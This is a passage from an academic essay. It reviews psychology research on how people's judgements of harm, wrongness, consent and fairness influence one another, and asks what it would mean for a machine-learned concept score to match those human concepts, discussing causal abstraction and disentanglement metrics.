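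A different objection is that people do report harm, but do so to justify a verdict they have already reached. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use the term "factualization" for constructing factual-sounding reasons for moral evaluations. In work on disgust, for example, people say they refuse juice that has had a cockroach in it because of the health risk, yet they still refuse it when an experimenter tells them the cockroach was sterile.

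Whether such a person really perceives harm or just needs a reason for the verdict is an important question in psychology, but it matters less for the arrow from wrongness to reported harm, which exists on both accounts. Harm labels record what people report, so a supervisor who trains a model on them will get the effect of the moral verdict either way. The question matters more for the arrow from harm to wrongness, because harm could make the act seem even worse only if the person really perceives it.

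In *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*, Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015) surveyed voters over time to separate the two directions of influence. In September 2012 they surveyed 1,513 eligible voters, a little under half of whom answered again before election day. People wrote down the consequences they expected if each candidate won, rated how harmful or beneficial these would be, and said how far their view of each candidate reflected their sense of right and wrong.

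Expected harm in the first survey did not predict a rise in moral conviction by the second. But people who supported their candidate with stronger moral conviction later came to expect more benefit from his victory and, unexpectedly, less harm from his opponent's. This last result conflicts with the simple idea that stronger moral feelings make people see more harm.

The null result for harm is less damaging to Gray's theory than it looks. The average rating of harm from the other candidate was already above 6.3 on a seven-point scale, which left little variation to predict anything with. The overall result for benefits also averages over differences between groups. Expecting benefits from one's own candidate predicted growing moral conviction about the opponent among liberals and conservatives (standardized effects of 0.12 and 0.21) but declining conviction among moderates (−0.20). Moral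 conviction about a politician also differs somewhat from a judgement that an act is wrong. And if judgements of harm and wrongness settle within seconds of hearing a story, two surveys weeks apart would measure them only after they had stopped changing.

### When a moral verdict changes a factual one

"Harm" is partly an evaluative word, so it is perhaps unsurprising that people's moral opinions affect how they apply it. Similar experiments have found that moral opinions also affect judgements that sound purely factual.

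The philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment. Although the chairman doesn't care about the environment, about 82% of people said that he harmed it intentionally. When Knobe changed "harm" to "help" and left the chairman just as indifferent, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Other researchers have replicated this result, known as the side-effect effect, many times.

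The implications for the arrows are less certain. People may condemn the chairman, and the condemnation may then distort their view of his intentions. Alternatively, "intentionally" may be partly a moral word in ordinary use, in which case people who apply it unevenly are using it correctly. Changing one word also changes several things about the story, including whether the chairman ignores a reason against his plan (in the "harm" version) or a reason in favour of it (in the "help" version). The experiment therefore establishes that the moral character of a side effect influences judgements of intention, but not that it does so through a judgement of wrongness.

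*Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) found that a person's motive affects how people judge the cause of an accident. In the first study, 174 students read about John, who injures another driver while driving at 40 miles an hour in a 30 mph zone. He is hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents in one version, and a vial of cocaine in the other. Each story also contains another possible cause, such as oil on the road. When asked for the primary cause of the accident, 43 of the 87 students who read about the present named John's behaviour, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine.

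Some of the students may have understood "primary cause" as a question about blame. Others may have imagined that a man with cocaine to hide would drive more recklessly, although the stated speed was the same. A direct rating of how far John caused the accident changed less, from 5.7 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The other cause affected this rating far more. It was 3.9 when the other driver had run a stop sign and over 7 when the second cause was either oil or a branch that hid the sign.

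In Alicke's fourth study, moral evaluation affected students' causal judgements, but much less than the medical facts did. Alicke asked 382 students about a man who poisons his business partner, either deliberately or by mistake. The score was the man's causal rating minus the average rating of the other causes. Deliberate poisoning raised it by 0.8 points. Whether the partner would have died without the poison changed it by 5.9 points, and whether the poison was enough to kill him changed it by 4.2.

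Beliefs about consequences are closer to harm. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) asked people how wrong an act was in itself, regardless of its consequences, and what they expected it to achieve. The acts came from real controversies and from invented dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. The more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less they expected it to bring any benefit. This agreement between beliefs and evaluations makes hard dilemmas look easier than they are.

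That correlation has other possible explanations. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* points out that Liu and Ditto see their findings as consistent with research on ideologically motivated thinking, and political loyalty could shape both a person's moral view and their factual beliefs. Liu and Ditto therefore also ran an experiment. People read essays about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself, with no information about its effects, and their beliefs about its costs and benefits shifted to match the essay's moral position. Because the experimenters changed the moral argument directly, a common cause such as party loyalty cannot explain the difference. Readers could still have filled in missing facts by assuming that people who make a good moral case probably have the evidence on their side too.

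Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that this habit leads groups with different moral values to also hold different factual beliefs. People may not regard it as an error. Three studies in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* found that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence alone doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent. Someone who wants a machine to reproduce human judgements of harm therefore has to decide whether the influence of moral verdicts on factual beliefs is part of the concept of harm or an error in applying it.

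### The arrows and the loop

The causal link from harm to wrongness has the best support. When experimenters changed how much somebody suffered, moral judgements changed accordingly, and both sides of the dispute accept that harm can make an act seem wrong. The strength of this effect probably varies between groups of people. Harm in the ordinary sense is not necessary for condemnation, since about half of the responses that Haidt and colleagues filtered for harmlessness still condemned the act.

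The studies of children and the essays on capital punishment give reasonable support for the arrow from wrongness to reported harm. When the facts are clear, this arrow is probably weaker than the one from harm to wrongness. The best available guide to its size is Alicke's work, which found moral effects of less than one point and factual effects of four to six, though it measured judgements of causation rather than harm. A moral judgement can change reported harm more when a story leaves the damage vague.

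If both arrows exist, the diagram has a loop, which the structural causal models used so far don't allow. Those models are acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. One solution is to give each judgement a time. Let H₀ and W₀ be an observer's first impressions of harm and wrongness on a ten-point scale, and suppose, with invented numbers, that

Hₜ₊₁ = 3 + 0.5 Wₜ and Wₜ₊₁ = 3 + 0.5 Hₜ.

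Every arrow now runs from an earlier judgement to a later one, so the loop is gone. If both first impressions are 3, both judgements rise to 4.5, then 5.25, then about 5.6, and settle at 6. They settle because the product of the two effects, 0.25, is less than 1. If the product were more than 1, each round would add more than the last until the ratings reached the end of the scale, much as opinions grow more extreme in Gray's theory.

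When the loop is unrolled like this, an experimenter has to specify when an intervention happens and how long it lasts. Setting only the first impression of harm to 8 has no lasting effect, since both judgements still settle at 6. Holding harm at 8 throughout brings wrongness to 7. If a new fact in the story adds one point to harm at every step, harm eventually rises by 1.33 and wrongness by 0.67. An experimenter who measured wrongness after a single step would find a rise of only 0.5.

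The time steps are a simplification. Gray's group describes harm and wrongness as adjusting to each other continuously, and nobody knows how long one round of adjustment would take. Researchers can make the steps shorter, or remove time from the two equations and solve them together, which gives the same settled values of 6. Either way, estimating the two effects separately requires judgements from more than one moment or separate manipulations of harm and wrongness. Ordinary labels provide neither, because they are collected once, after people have made up their minds.

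## Measuring how people judge consent and fairness

The assumptions in the running example are that agreement affects the verdicts on harm and unfairness, and that neither verdict affects agreement. Testing them starts with finding out what people count as agreement, because an employee can say yes to losing a Saturday shift and an observer may still not accept that she consented.

### What people accept as consent

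Most lawyers and philosophers hold that consent must be free, competent and informed, so a lie about something important to the person invalidates it. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), found that most Americans in her surveys don't think such a lie invalidates consent. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely tells her that he is single, and she agrees to sleep with him. One hundred people rated how far Ellen had consented, from 0 to 100. The average was 77, the most common answer was 100, and only 12% chose a number below 50. The same people rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness, so they weren't excusing him.

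Results in other settings were similar. The consent score was 67 for a patient whose surgeon lied about insurance cover and 73 for home buyers whose seller lied about termites.

To check whether these people took "consent" to mean simply saying yes, Sommers compared two acts that people in a pilot test had rated almost equally wrong: lying about being married (92 out of 100) and threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret (91). Another 111 people then read about a woman who agreed to sex because of one or the other. They rated her consent 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. People evidently think that consent takes more than saying yes, and that a threat undermines it far more than a lie does.

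Consent also affected how much punishment people wanted. In another story, while a patient is under anaesthetic for an ankle operation, her surgeon also removes a bunion, knowing that she will have to pay for it and doesn't want to. In one version she had refused the bunion removal. In the other she had agreed because the surgeon falsely told her that her insurance would cover it. People rated her consent at 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie, and thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating after the lie (5.0 against 6.2 on a seven-point scale). But 42 is below the midpoint, so the result shows only that people see more consent when a patient agrees because of a lie than when she refuses. That is weaker than Sommers's claim that most people see deceived agreement as consent.

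People think some lies undermine consent more than others. Sommers described a man named Brett who lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to help them learn. The professor lies either about whether the students will learn anything or about which part of the body he will examine. People thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but the lie about the body part undermined his consent more. Sommers concludes that a lie defeats consent when it concerns the essence of the act. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), a follow-up article, points out that testing this idea requires a measure of essence that doesn't rely on judgements of consent, because otherwise the explanation is circular.

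Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked whether people must decide well for their consent to count, or only be able to. In their first study, 364 people read about a man agreeing to surgery, sex or a police search. On a seven-point scale, they rated his consent 6.0 when he thought the decision through, 6.4 when he could have but didn't bother, and 4.8 when he lacked the ability. Failing to think it through didn't lower the rating, although people thought the careless man was less likely to have made the right choice. Lacking the ability did lower it, but the rating stayed above the midpoint of 4.

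These results suggest that, in the shift case, an observer would accept the employee's agreement if she said yes on impulse, and probably also if the manager had misled her about her pay. The observer would be much less likely to accept it if the manager had threatened her.

### Whether a bad outcome makes people see less consent

Adam Smith observed that people want to punish a man who carelessly throws a stone over a wall and kills somebody, but not one whose stone lands harmlessly. Research reviewed in *The Outcome Effect Among Perpetrators, Victims, and Bystanders* supports his observation that people judge the same act more harshly when the outcome is worse, finding that they consider it both more wrong and more blameworthy. If judgments of consent worked the same way, the harm an act caused would affect whether people judged that someone had agreed to it.

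Few experiments seem to have directly tested whether a worse outcome changes how people judge consent. The clearest evidence is a pair of small comparisons in Sommers's article. In one, a man lies to a partner about having HIV. Participants rated her consent at 54 when she avoided infection and 49 when she was infected. In the other, a surgeon lies about insurance, and participants rated the patient's consent at 68 when the wound healed cleanly and 71 when it became infected. The precision-weighted average of the two differences is a drop of less than half a point for the worse outcome. But each group had only 37 to 52 people, so the true effect could plausibly be 11 or 12 points in either direction. It is probably still much smaller than the 44-point gap in consent ratings between a lie and a threat.

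Both stories also state exactly what the person knew and said. Outcomes could matter more when the agreement is unclear, such as when the employee shrugs and says "I suppose so".

Sommers also has some evidence on whether wrongness affects consent. In a story about a police search based on a lie, officers found either child pornography or a bootleg recording of a musical. Participants rated the resident 86 out of 100 for being a bad person in the first version and 44 in the second, but they rated his consent 72 and 78, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the two versions differ in the character of the person consenting, not in the wrongness of what the police did to him.

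When Sommers compared the lie and the threat, ratings of consent and wrongness correlated at −0.16, which was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because she deliberately chose acts that nearly everybody condemns, so ratings of wrongness varied little. She estimated that each extra point of wrongness went with 0.37 points less consent, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.83 points less to 0.09 points more.

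A story about a bracelet gives a more detailed picture. Jessica is in hospital, and Sam, who cares only about the money, persuades her to let him sell a bracelet that she treasures. An innocent buyer, Melanie, then pays for it online. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers again varied whether Jessica could think clearly and whether she did:

| | Thought it through | Able to, but didn't | Unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
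| Jessica's consent (1–7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Sam's sale was morally acceptable (1–7) | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Melanie now owns the bracelet | 81% | 57% | 21% |

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers emphasize that people could condemn Sam and still accept the consent, as they did on average in the middle column. But consent ratings fell by a full point there, which had not happened in their earlier studies. They suggest that people took Jessica's rash decision as a sign that she wasn't really capable, and several participants did write that surgery must have worn her down. Sam's conduct also looked much worse in that version, so disapproval of Sam may have made people readier to doubt Jessica's capacity. Judgments of wrongness would then be affecting judgments of consent, and the experiment cannot rule this out because both things changed together. The researchers also dropped about half of the 303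 people they recruited, mostly for failing comprehension questions, leaving groups of 43, 49 and 61. Dropping people after they have read the story can make randomly assigned groups less alike.

Two other lines of research are relevant to the question but don't answer it. Langford, Demaree-Cotton and Johnston (2026), in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, told 225 people in the UK about Jane, who agrees to donate her frozen eggs to research. After rating her consent, people learned either that the donation had gone ahead or that regulations had blocked it and Jane had thrown the eggs away. Learning that the donation had been blocked lowered ratings of her autonomy from 5.5 to 4.0 out of 7. One of the statements they rated was that Jane had been unable to make a decision in line with her preferences, although she had made that decision before the news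 arrived. Later events may therefore affect judgements closely related to consent, but people may also have taken the statement to be about whether Jane could carry out her decision.

In *Consent, wantedness, and pleasure*, Hills (2019) varied all three features in short descriptions of sexual encounters. *Understanding How University Students Use Perceptions of Consent, Wantedness, and Pleasure* (Hills, Pleva and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants called only 65% of the non-consensual encounters rape, and were less likely to do so when the person had wanted sex or had felt pleasure. Yet when asked directly, they could tell which encounters were consensual. Because their use of the label "rape" varied with pleasure, even though the law defines rape by consent, a model trained on that label would learn a mixture of consent and something closer to harm.

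### Feinberg's definition of harm

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) links consent and harm by definition. In the sense of "harm" that Feinberg wanted criminal law to use, one person harms another only by setting back their interests in a way that wrongs them. A person who freely consents is not wronged, and so is not harmed, even if they lose something. An employee who volunteers to give up her Saturday shift loses a day's pay, but by this definition her manager has not harmed her.

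This would empty two cells of the running example's table. Ten of its 100 cases are harmful despite agreement, and Feinberg would count them as losses without harm. If the 40 harmful cases without agreement stay as they are, the probability of harm falls to 0.4. Changing only the meaning of "harm" would therefore move the correlation between agreement and harm from −0.6 to (0 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.49), or about −0.82.

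To test whether people use "harm" as Feinberg defines it, researchers could ask whether "she freely agreed, and it harmed her" sounds contradictory. They could also ask separately how much worse off the employee is and whether the manager wronged her. Under his definition, whether she agreed should affect only the answer about wronging. If people also said she was worse off when she hadn't agreed, even though she lost the same pay, then agreement would have a psychological effect on their judgments beyond its role in the definition.

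A single rating of harm could not distinguish the definition from a very strong causal effect, since either could bring the rating to zero whenever the person agreed. No survey could refute Feinberg, because he was proposing how the law should use a word, not describing how people use it.

Feinberg's definition of harm also depends on what counts as consent. Sommers quotes his view that taking someone's property with fraudulently obtained consent is no different in principle from taking it without consent. Most of her respondents, however, counted consent obtained by fraud as consent. If we combine Feinberg's definition with the public's idea of consent, a surgeon who tricks a patient into an expensive operation has not harmed the patient. People who read the bunion story would probably reject this, since their average rating for punishing the surgeon for the lie was 6.5 out of 7. A supervisor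 could accidentally produce this result by combining a definition of harm from philosophy with consent labels from a public survey.

### Two kinds of fairness

According to moral foundations theory, people everywhere share a handful of basic moral concerns, which cultures develop differently. The original list was care (concern about harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the theory's questionnaire with data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality, the concern that people should get the same, and proportionality, the concern that people should get what they have earned.

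Proportionality and equality can conflict. If the manager gives the Saturday shift to the hardest worker, who has already had the last three, the decision is fair by proportionality and unfair by equality. In the running example, U records only that an observer called the change unfair, so two observers could disagree about U while agreeing on every fact and on what each kind of fairness requires.

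Langford and colleagues tested how consent relates to fairness by telling people that Jane had received detailed information about the research, general information or none. They combined ratings of whether she was treated fairly and whether she was treated wrongly into one score. When the donation went ahead, the scores were 6.4, 6.0 and 4.1, respectively. When it did not go ahead, they were 4.7, 4.9 and 4.8, so the information made no clear difference.

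If this pattern is general, the running example is too simple, because its probabilities for an unfairness verdict would have to depend on the outcome as well as on agreement. But the experiment doesn't establish that consent itself affects fairness. Keeping information from Jane may be unfair whatever people think about her consent. The score also mixes fairness with general wrongness, so we can't tell which of them changed.

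### Correlations across people and within one person

People answering the moral foundations questionnaire rate how much they agree with general statements, such as that harder workers should earn more. Each person gets one score per foundation. If care and equality scores correlate, people who care more about suffering also tend to care more about equality. The correlation doesn't show that judging a particular act harmful makes a person more likely to call it unfair.

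Suppose three observers each rate two cases for harm and unfairness on a ten-point scale:

| | Case 1 (harm, unfairness) | Case 2 (harm, unfairness) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Ben | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Carla | 6, 8 | 8, 6 | 7, 7 |

The averages have a correlation of 1 because Carla is harsher than Ben about everything, and Ben is harsher than Ana. But each person gives a lower unfairness rating to the case they find more harmful, so the correlation within each person is −1. Pooling all six pairs of ratings without recording who gave them produces a correlation of 0.45. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be less extreme, but they show that the three correlations can differ even in sign.

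A questionnaire score resembles the last column. It can help predict which observers will be harsh, but a supervisor needs the middle columns to know how the unfairness verdict should change when the harm verdict does. Filling in those columns requires each person to judge several cases, and even then only an experiment can show which verdict influences the other.

Sommers's correlation of −0.16 has a similar limitation. Each person in that study judged one story, so the figure compares different people. It doesn't show what would happen to one person's view of the consent if they came to see the act as worse.

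### Whose judgements a machine should match

People differ in how their judgments are connected, as well as in how harshly they judge. In the 2023 questionnaire data, the foundation most closely connected with the others varied between populations. In the election survey by Brandt and colleagues, the links differed between moderates and other voters. In the United States, people on the left tend to score higher on equality and people on the right on proportionality, but groups with different average scores may still connect harm and unfairness in the same way.

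For consent, Sommers reports no consistent differences by gender, age, race, education or income, and warns that so many comparisons will produce some false positives. Her conclusion seems too cautious about age. In about two dozen scenarios, chance alone should produce one or two significant age differences. She found six, and in all of them older people saw more consent. All the participants were American, so the data don't show whether judgements of consent differ between countries.

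Averages can hide this variation. In the HIV story with infection, the standard deviation of the consent ratings was 42, when the largest possible on that scale is about 50, so most people must have answered near one end or the other. The average was 49, which could be mistaken for uncertainty, and a model that reported 49 would match almost nobody's answer.

Pooling people's judgments can also add a link to the graph that no individual's graph has. In the running example, 70% of actions without agreement are unfair, whether or not they are harmful. Suppose this 70% is an average over two equally large groups of observers. Without agreement, strict observers call 95% of actions harmful and 90% unfair, and lenient observers call 65% harmful and 50% unfair. Within each group, the harm and unfairness verdicts are independent once the agreement is known, but in the pooled labels they are correlated.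 The share of actions without agreement judged both harmful and unfair is (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.50) / 2, or 59%. So the unfairness rate is 0.59 / 0.80, or 74%, among harmful cases, and 0.11 / 0.20, or 55%, among harmless ones.

Harm and unfairness verdicts are correlated in the pooled labels only because strict observers are more likely to give both. An analyst who saw only those labels would wrongly conclude that harm and unfairness are directly connected. Recording who supplied each label, and analysing people or groups separately, would avoid this mistake. Many datasets keep only an average or a majority vote, so nobody can check for it.

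Even with perfect data, a model's supervisor would have to choose whose judgements to use before measuring the graph, because there may be no single graph for everyone. A hospital that supervises a model through a "consent" score could match the score to the public's judgements or to medical law. The public mostly accepts a patient's agreement as consent after a lie about insurance, but medical law does not. Sommers argues that the public's concept protects autonomy poorly, because it relies on a fixed standard of what matters rather than on what matters to the person consenting. That is a good reason for the hospital to follow the law. A company that wants to predict whether customers will feel they agreed to something has a better reason to match the public.

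### The evidence for each pair

The table separates the two directions where the evidence differs. "Harm" has its ordinary meaning unless the row mentions Feinberg.

| Pair | Kind of dependence | Strength of the evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent → harm | True by definition in Feinberg's sense; possibly causal in the ordinary sense | Indirect. Sommers found that consent reduces the punishment people want, and Hills linked it to perceived distress | Ratings of loss and of wronging, collected separately while only the agreement changes |
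| Harm → consent | Causal, if it exists | Weak. Two small comparisons by Sommers found no clear effect | Larger experiments, especially with unclear agreement |
| Consent → fairness | Causal, or a shared cause such as how much the person was told | Weak. One experiment by Langford and colleagues, with fairness and wrongness combined | Separate ratings of equality and proportionality, with the information held fixed |
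| Fairness → consent | Unknown | Very weak. Studies of wrongness are the nearest evidence, and they are inconclusive | Any experiment that changes fairness alone |
| Harm and fairness | Unknown; possibly a common cause, direct influence or overlapping meanings | Questionnaires compare people's general concerns, not their verdicts on cases | Repeated judgements from the same people, and experiments that change each verdict in turn |

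## Stating what a machine must match when human concepts affect one another

A supervisor who has decided whose judgements to use, and has some idea of how those judgements depend on one another, still needs to know what would count as a faithful machine version of them. A harm score can match every label and still respond wrongly when somebody changes the agreement, so accuracy on each label isn't enough. Marconato and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a machine's variables "aligned" with a person's concepts if each variable keeps the meaning of the concept it is named after. "Alignment" has a broader meaning in AI safety, so "concept match" is a clearer name.

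### Names, knobs and two conditions

The framework has three sets of variables. Factors in the world produce an input, such as a picture or a written story. The machine turns the input into variables, and a person turns the same input into concepts. The person's concepts can differ from the factors in the world. For example, most people can see that an apple is red without understanding the biology that made it look ripe. The machine's variables can therefore only match a particular person's concepts, and a variable that matches a doctor's concept may not match a patient's.

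Marconato and colleagues describe naming the machine's variables as a game in which a person has one knob for each concept. The person turns one knob and watches the machine. If turning the "harm" knob changes one of the machine's variables in a way the person can follow, that variable gets the name "harm". In practice, turning a knob means finding or writing inputs in which the concept differs.

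In the simplest case, the person can change each concept without affecting the others. The match then requires each named machine variable M to have the form M = μ(G, N), where G is one concept, N is independent noise and μ meets two conditions:

- M follows one concept only. As long as G stays fixed, M doesn't change, even if somebody forces the other concepts to change.
- M follows that concept monotonically. As G rises, the average of M always rises or always falls.

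The first condition rules out mixed representations, such as the earlier harm score H + 0.5 × (1 − C), but allows several variables to follow the same concept.

The first condition alone would allow a scrambled scale, which the second condition excludes. Suppose harm has five levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and the machine's variable takes the values 2, 4, 0, 3 and 1 for them, in that order. The variable depends on harm alone, so it meets the first condition, and anyone who knew the mapping could recover the level exactly. But a supervisor who flagged every value above 2 would catch levels 1 and 3 and miss level 4, the most severe.

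Even a monotonic relationship can be increasing or decreasing, so a variable named "harm" could be high when there is no harm. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a machine's "Latin" concepts mean the opposite of their English counterparts, although every calculation is correct. Matching the concepts with a probe and swapping the labels fixes this.

It also leaves the spacing of the scale open, which matters when a supervisor compares averages. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 10 and the machine's score is the square of the harm. One policy always causes harm of 5, and another causes 9 half the time and none otherwise. The second causes less harm on average (4.5 against 5) but has the higher average score (40.5 against 25). *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that nobody can estimate an average causal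 effect from variables known only up to this kind of rescaling. Yes-or-no concepts avoid the problem because they have only two levels.

### Blocks of concepts

A machine may store related concepts together. For example, it might record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in terms of left–right and up–down. Neither of the machine's variables matches a single one of the person's concepts, but the pair carries the same information.

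Marconato and colleagues therefore also define a match between blocks. Each block of machine variables must follow only one block of concepts, though mixing within a block is allowed. Instead of monotonicity, they require that the average readings of a machine block determine the values of its concepts, and that the relation be "simulatable", meaning that the person can anticipate how the machine's variables will respond to a change.

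Even when a block identifies every concept in it, a supervisor may be unable to set a limit on one of them. Suppose harm and unfairness share a block and the machine stores H + 2U, where H is 1 if a case is harmful, U is 1 if it is unfair, and each is otherwise 0. The four possible values, from 0 to 3, identify both verdicts exactly, and the rule is easy to learn. But harmful cases have the values 1 and 3 and harmless ones have 0 and 2, so no threshold separates them. A supervisor who wants to set a limit on harm has to give harm its own block.

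### When one concept changes another

In the general case, changing the value of one concept changes the values of others. In Marconato and colleagues' example of the heated metal, the person knows that temperature affects colour, and this dependence is part of what they mean by "temperature". They would not call a machine variable "temperature" if the machine's colour variable did not change when the metal got hotter.

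Suppose the metal is a grey steel bar and somebody heats it from 20°C to 700°C. The machine's Celsius variable goes from 20 to 700, the Fahrenheit variable from 68 to 1,292, and the colour variable from grey to dull red. Painting the cold bar red instead changes only the colour variable. Covering the bar in heat-resistant grey paint and heating it only to 200°C, where it doesn't glow, changes both temperature variables but not the colour variable. All three results are right, and each machine variable follows a single concept throughout.

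The same reasoning applies to the shift case. Suppose that each of the machine's scores for agreement, harm and unfairness is 10 when the observer's verdict is yes and 0 when it is no. The average harm score after a forced change in the agreement is

10 × P(H=1 | do(C=c)) + 0 × P(H=0 | do(C=c)).

The harm score is 8 under do(C=0) and 2 under do(C=1), the level that goes with consent. The average unfairness score falls from 7 to 3. Under do(H=1), the agreement score still averages 5, because harm doesn't affect agreement in this example.

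The machine can produce these numbers without an internal link from agreement to harm. When somebody rewrites the story so that the employee agrees, the machine works out each score from the new story. The harm score falls because the harm verdict it follows has fallen. Similarly, a thermometer and a light meter pointed at the steel bar both respond when it heats up, although no wire connects them.

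Marconato and colleagues prove that, in any block-wise match, once a block of concepts is fixed, forcing other concepts to change has no further effect on the corresponding machine block. They also prove that different settings of the concepts give different average readings. The effects of one concept on another therefore carry over to the machine through the input. For reading scores, then, separate outputs for entangled concepts are not a defect.

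### When the readings match but the machine responds wrongly

Pushing the thermometer's needle up to 700 doesn't change the light meter's reading. Similarly, raising the agreement score in a machine whose scores aren't linked doesn't change the harm score. Marconato and colleagues give this as a failure case for their own definition. Every reading matches, but changing the machine's temperature variable doesn't change its colour variable, whereas changing the real temperature would change both.

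A stricter requirement, called causal abstraction, rules this out. It compares two methods of working out the result of a change to a human concept. One makes the change, lets its effects spread through the person's causal model, and translates the result into machine readings. The other translates the change into a change in the machine's own variable and lets its effects spread through the machine. The machine's causal model is an abstraction of the person's if both methods give the same distribution of readings for every possible intervention, including those that force several concepts at once.

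The table compares the two for three machines whose readings all match the observer's verdicts perfectly. In the third machine, the internal links run from harm to agreement to unfairness, as in the alternative causal story that produces the same 100 cases. Each cell gives the average scores for agreement, harm and unfairness, in that order.

| Forced change | Correct result | Machine with no links | Links from agreement to harm and unfairness | Links from harm to agreement to unfairness |
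|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Agreement set to yes | 10, 2, 3 | 10, 5, 5 | 10, 2, 3 | 10, 5, 3 |
| Harm set to yes | 5, 10, 5 | 5, 10, 5 | 5, 10, 5 | 2, 10, 6.2 |

The machine with no links gives the right answer when somebody changes the harm score and the wrong one when they change the agreement score. The third machine gets both wrong. A supervisor could find these differences by changing scores inside the machine, but not just by reading the scores. Such experiments are much easier on machines than on people, since a researcher can rerun a machine on the same input as often as they like.

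A machine can therefore represent the values of concepts without representing the relations between them. Matching the values is enough for a supervisor who only reads scores, but the relations must match too if the supervisor changes one score and relies on what the machine does next. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim similarly show that neither ordinary black-box predictors nor concept-based ones can, in general, answer "what if" questions from the model and observational data. They propose building models specifically to answer such questions.

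Marconato and colleagues distinguish a match between a probe's output and the human concept from "faithfulness", which concerns the relation between that output and the model's own representation. A probe's harm score could match the observer's verdicts perfectly even if the model didn't use that information in its decisions. Changing the score might then have no effect on the model's behaviour.

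### What the framework takes for granted

The framework's causal models contain no loops, so if judgements of harm and wrongness influence each other, the modeller has to unroll the loop into successive judgements before the definitions apply.

The models can include common causes, but the framework assumes that no variable outside the model affects two variables within it. Pooling strict and lenient observers, as in the earlier example, breaks this assumption. An analyst who overlooked the two groups might draw an arrow from harm to unfairness. For actions without agreement, causal abstraction would then require that forcing the machine's harm score from no to yes raise its unfairness score from 5.5 to 7.4, matching the pooled rates of 55% and 74%. A machine could pass this test by having a link from harm to unfairness that exists in no observer's judgement.

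Moral concepts are also harder to change in an experiment than the temperature of metal. Temperature is a factor in the world, so changing it changes the picture that both the person and the machine receive. A harm verdict exists only in the observer's mind, so changing it directly would leave the story as it was and give the machine nothing new to read. Marconato and colleagues apply their definition to human concepts by averaging over the inputs that go with each verdict. An experimenter has to rewrite the story to change the harm verdict without directly changing the verdict on agreement. As the line about needing the money for rent showed, a rewrite can easily affect both.

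Whether a transformation is simulatable depends on whether people can follow it. Marconato and colleagues say that rotating and rescaling a pair of coordinates should be easy enough to follow, while some other invertible transformations would not be. In their preprint, they suggest settling such cases with user studies, but the published version omits this suggestion. Until someone runs those studies, the block-wise definition has no agreed test for simulatability, one of its two conditions.

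A machine's concepts don't have to match people's perfectly. People communicate well enough even when they mean slightly different things by the same word, and a model that sorts apples by ripeness needs to match people's concept of red but perhaps not of blue. Because the acceptable amount of mismatch depends on the use, it is important to measure how large the mismatch is.

### Metrics for the match

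The same three researchers had already measured a match in *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), a paper on a type of concept bottleneck. They assumed that no concept affected another and used a metric called linear DCI. It predicts each concept from a weighted sum of the machine's variables and gives a high score if each variable helps to predict only one concept. In their 2023 paper they recommend measuring the two conditions separately, using forced changes for the first, but concede that no existing metric suits entangled concepts. The published version adds that the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, and twenty have over a million.

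Later tests of the standard metrics support this concession. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that several of them never reach their maximum when the underlying factors depend strongly on each other. A machine would therefore lose points on those metrics because the concepts themselves are dependent, even if it represented them correctly.

The opposite error also occurs. A popular metric called MCC pairs each concept with a machine variable and averages the sizes of the correlations. Suppose a machine has a perfect agreement score and the mixed harm score H + 0.5 × (1 − C). Its MCC on the shift data is 0.98, but it would be 0.95 if agreement and harm were uncorrelated. The correlation between the concepts makes the mixing harder to detect.

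Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied this effect with artificial representations, so they knew exactly how much mixing each contained. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC reached 0.97 for a mixed representation, while the DCI score for such representations fell close to zero. MCC can also be high by chance when there are few examples. With half as many machine variables as examples, random noise scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random representation's score alongside the real one. This seems essential when a language model has thousands of activations and there are only a few hundred labelled cases.

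They also considered quantities linked by a formula. In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a machine that stores the current and resistance loses no information by leaving out the voltage. None of the metrics they tested could detect this. The same problem probably arises for "theft", which a person can infer from the taking and the lack of consent, but their study didn't cover yes-or-no concepts.

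Yao and colleagues propose T-MEX, a metric that allows concepts to affect one another. It tests whether each machine variable is still related to each concept once the other concepts are known. The score counts the results that differ from what the intended match predicts, so lower is better. Among cases in the shift data with the same harm and unfairness verdicts, the clean harm score doesn't vary with agreement, but the mixed score is half a point higher without agreement. T-MEX can therefore detect the mixing despite the correlation.

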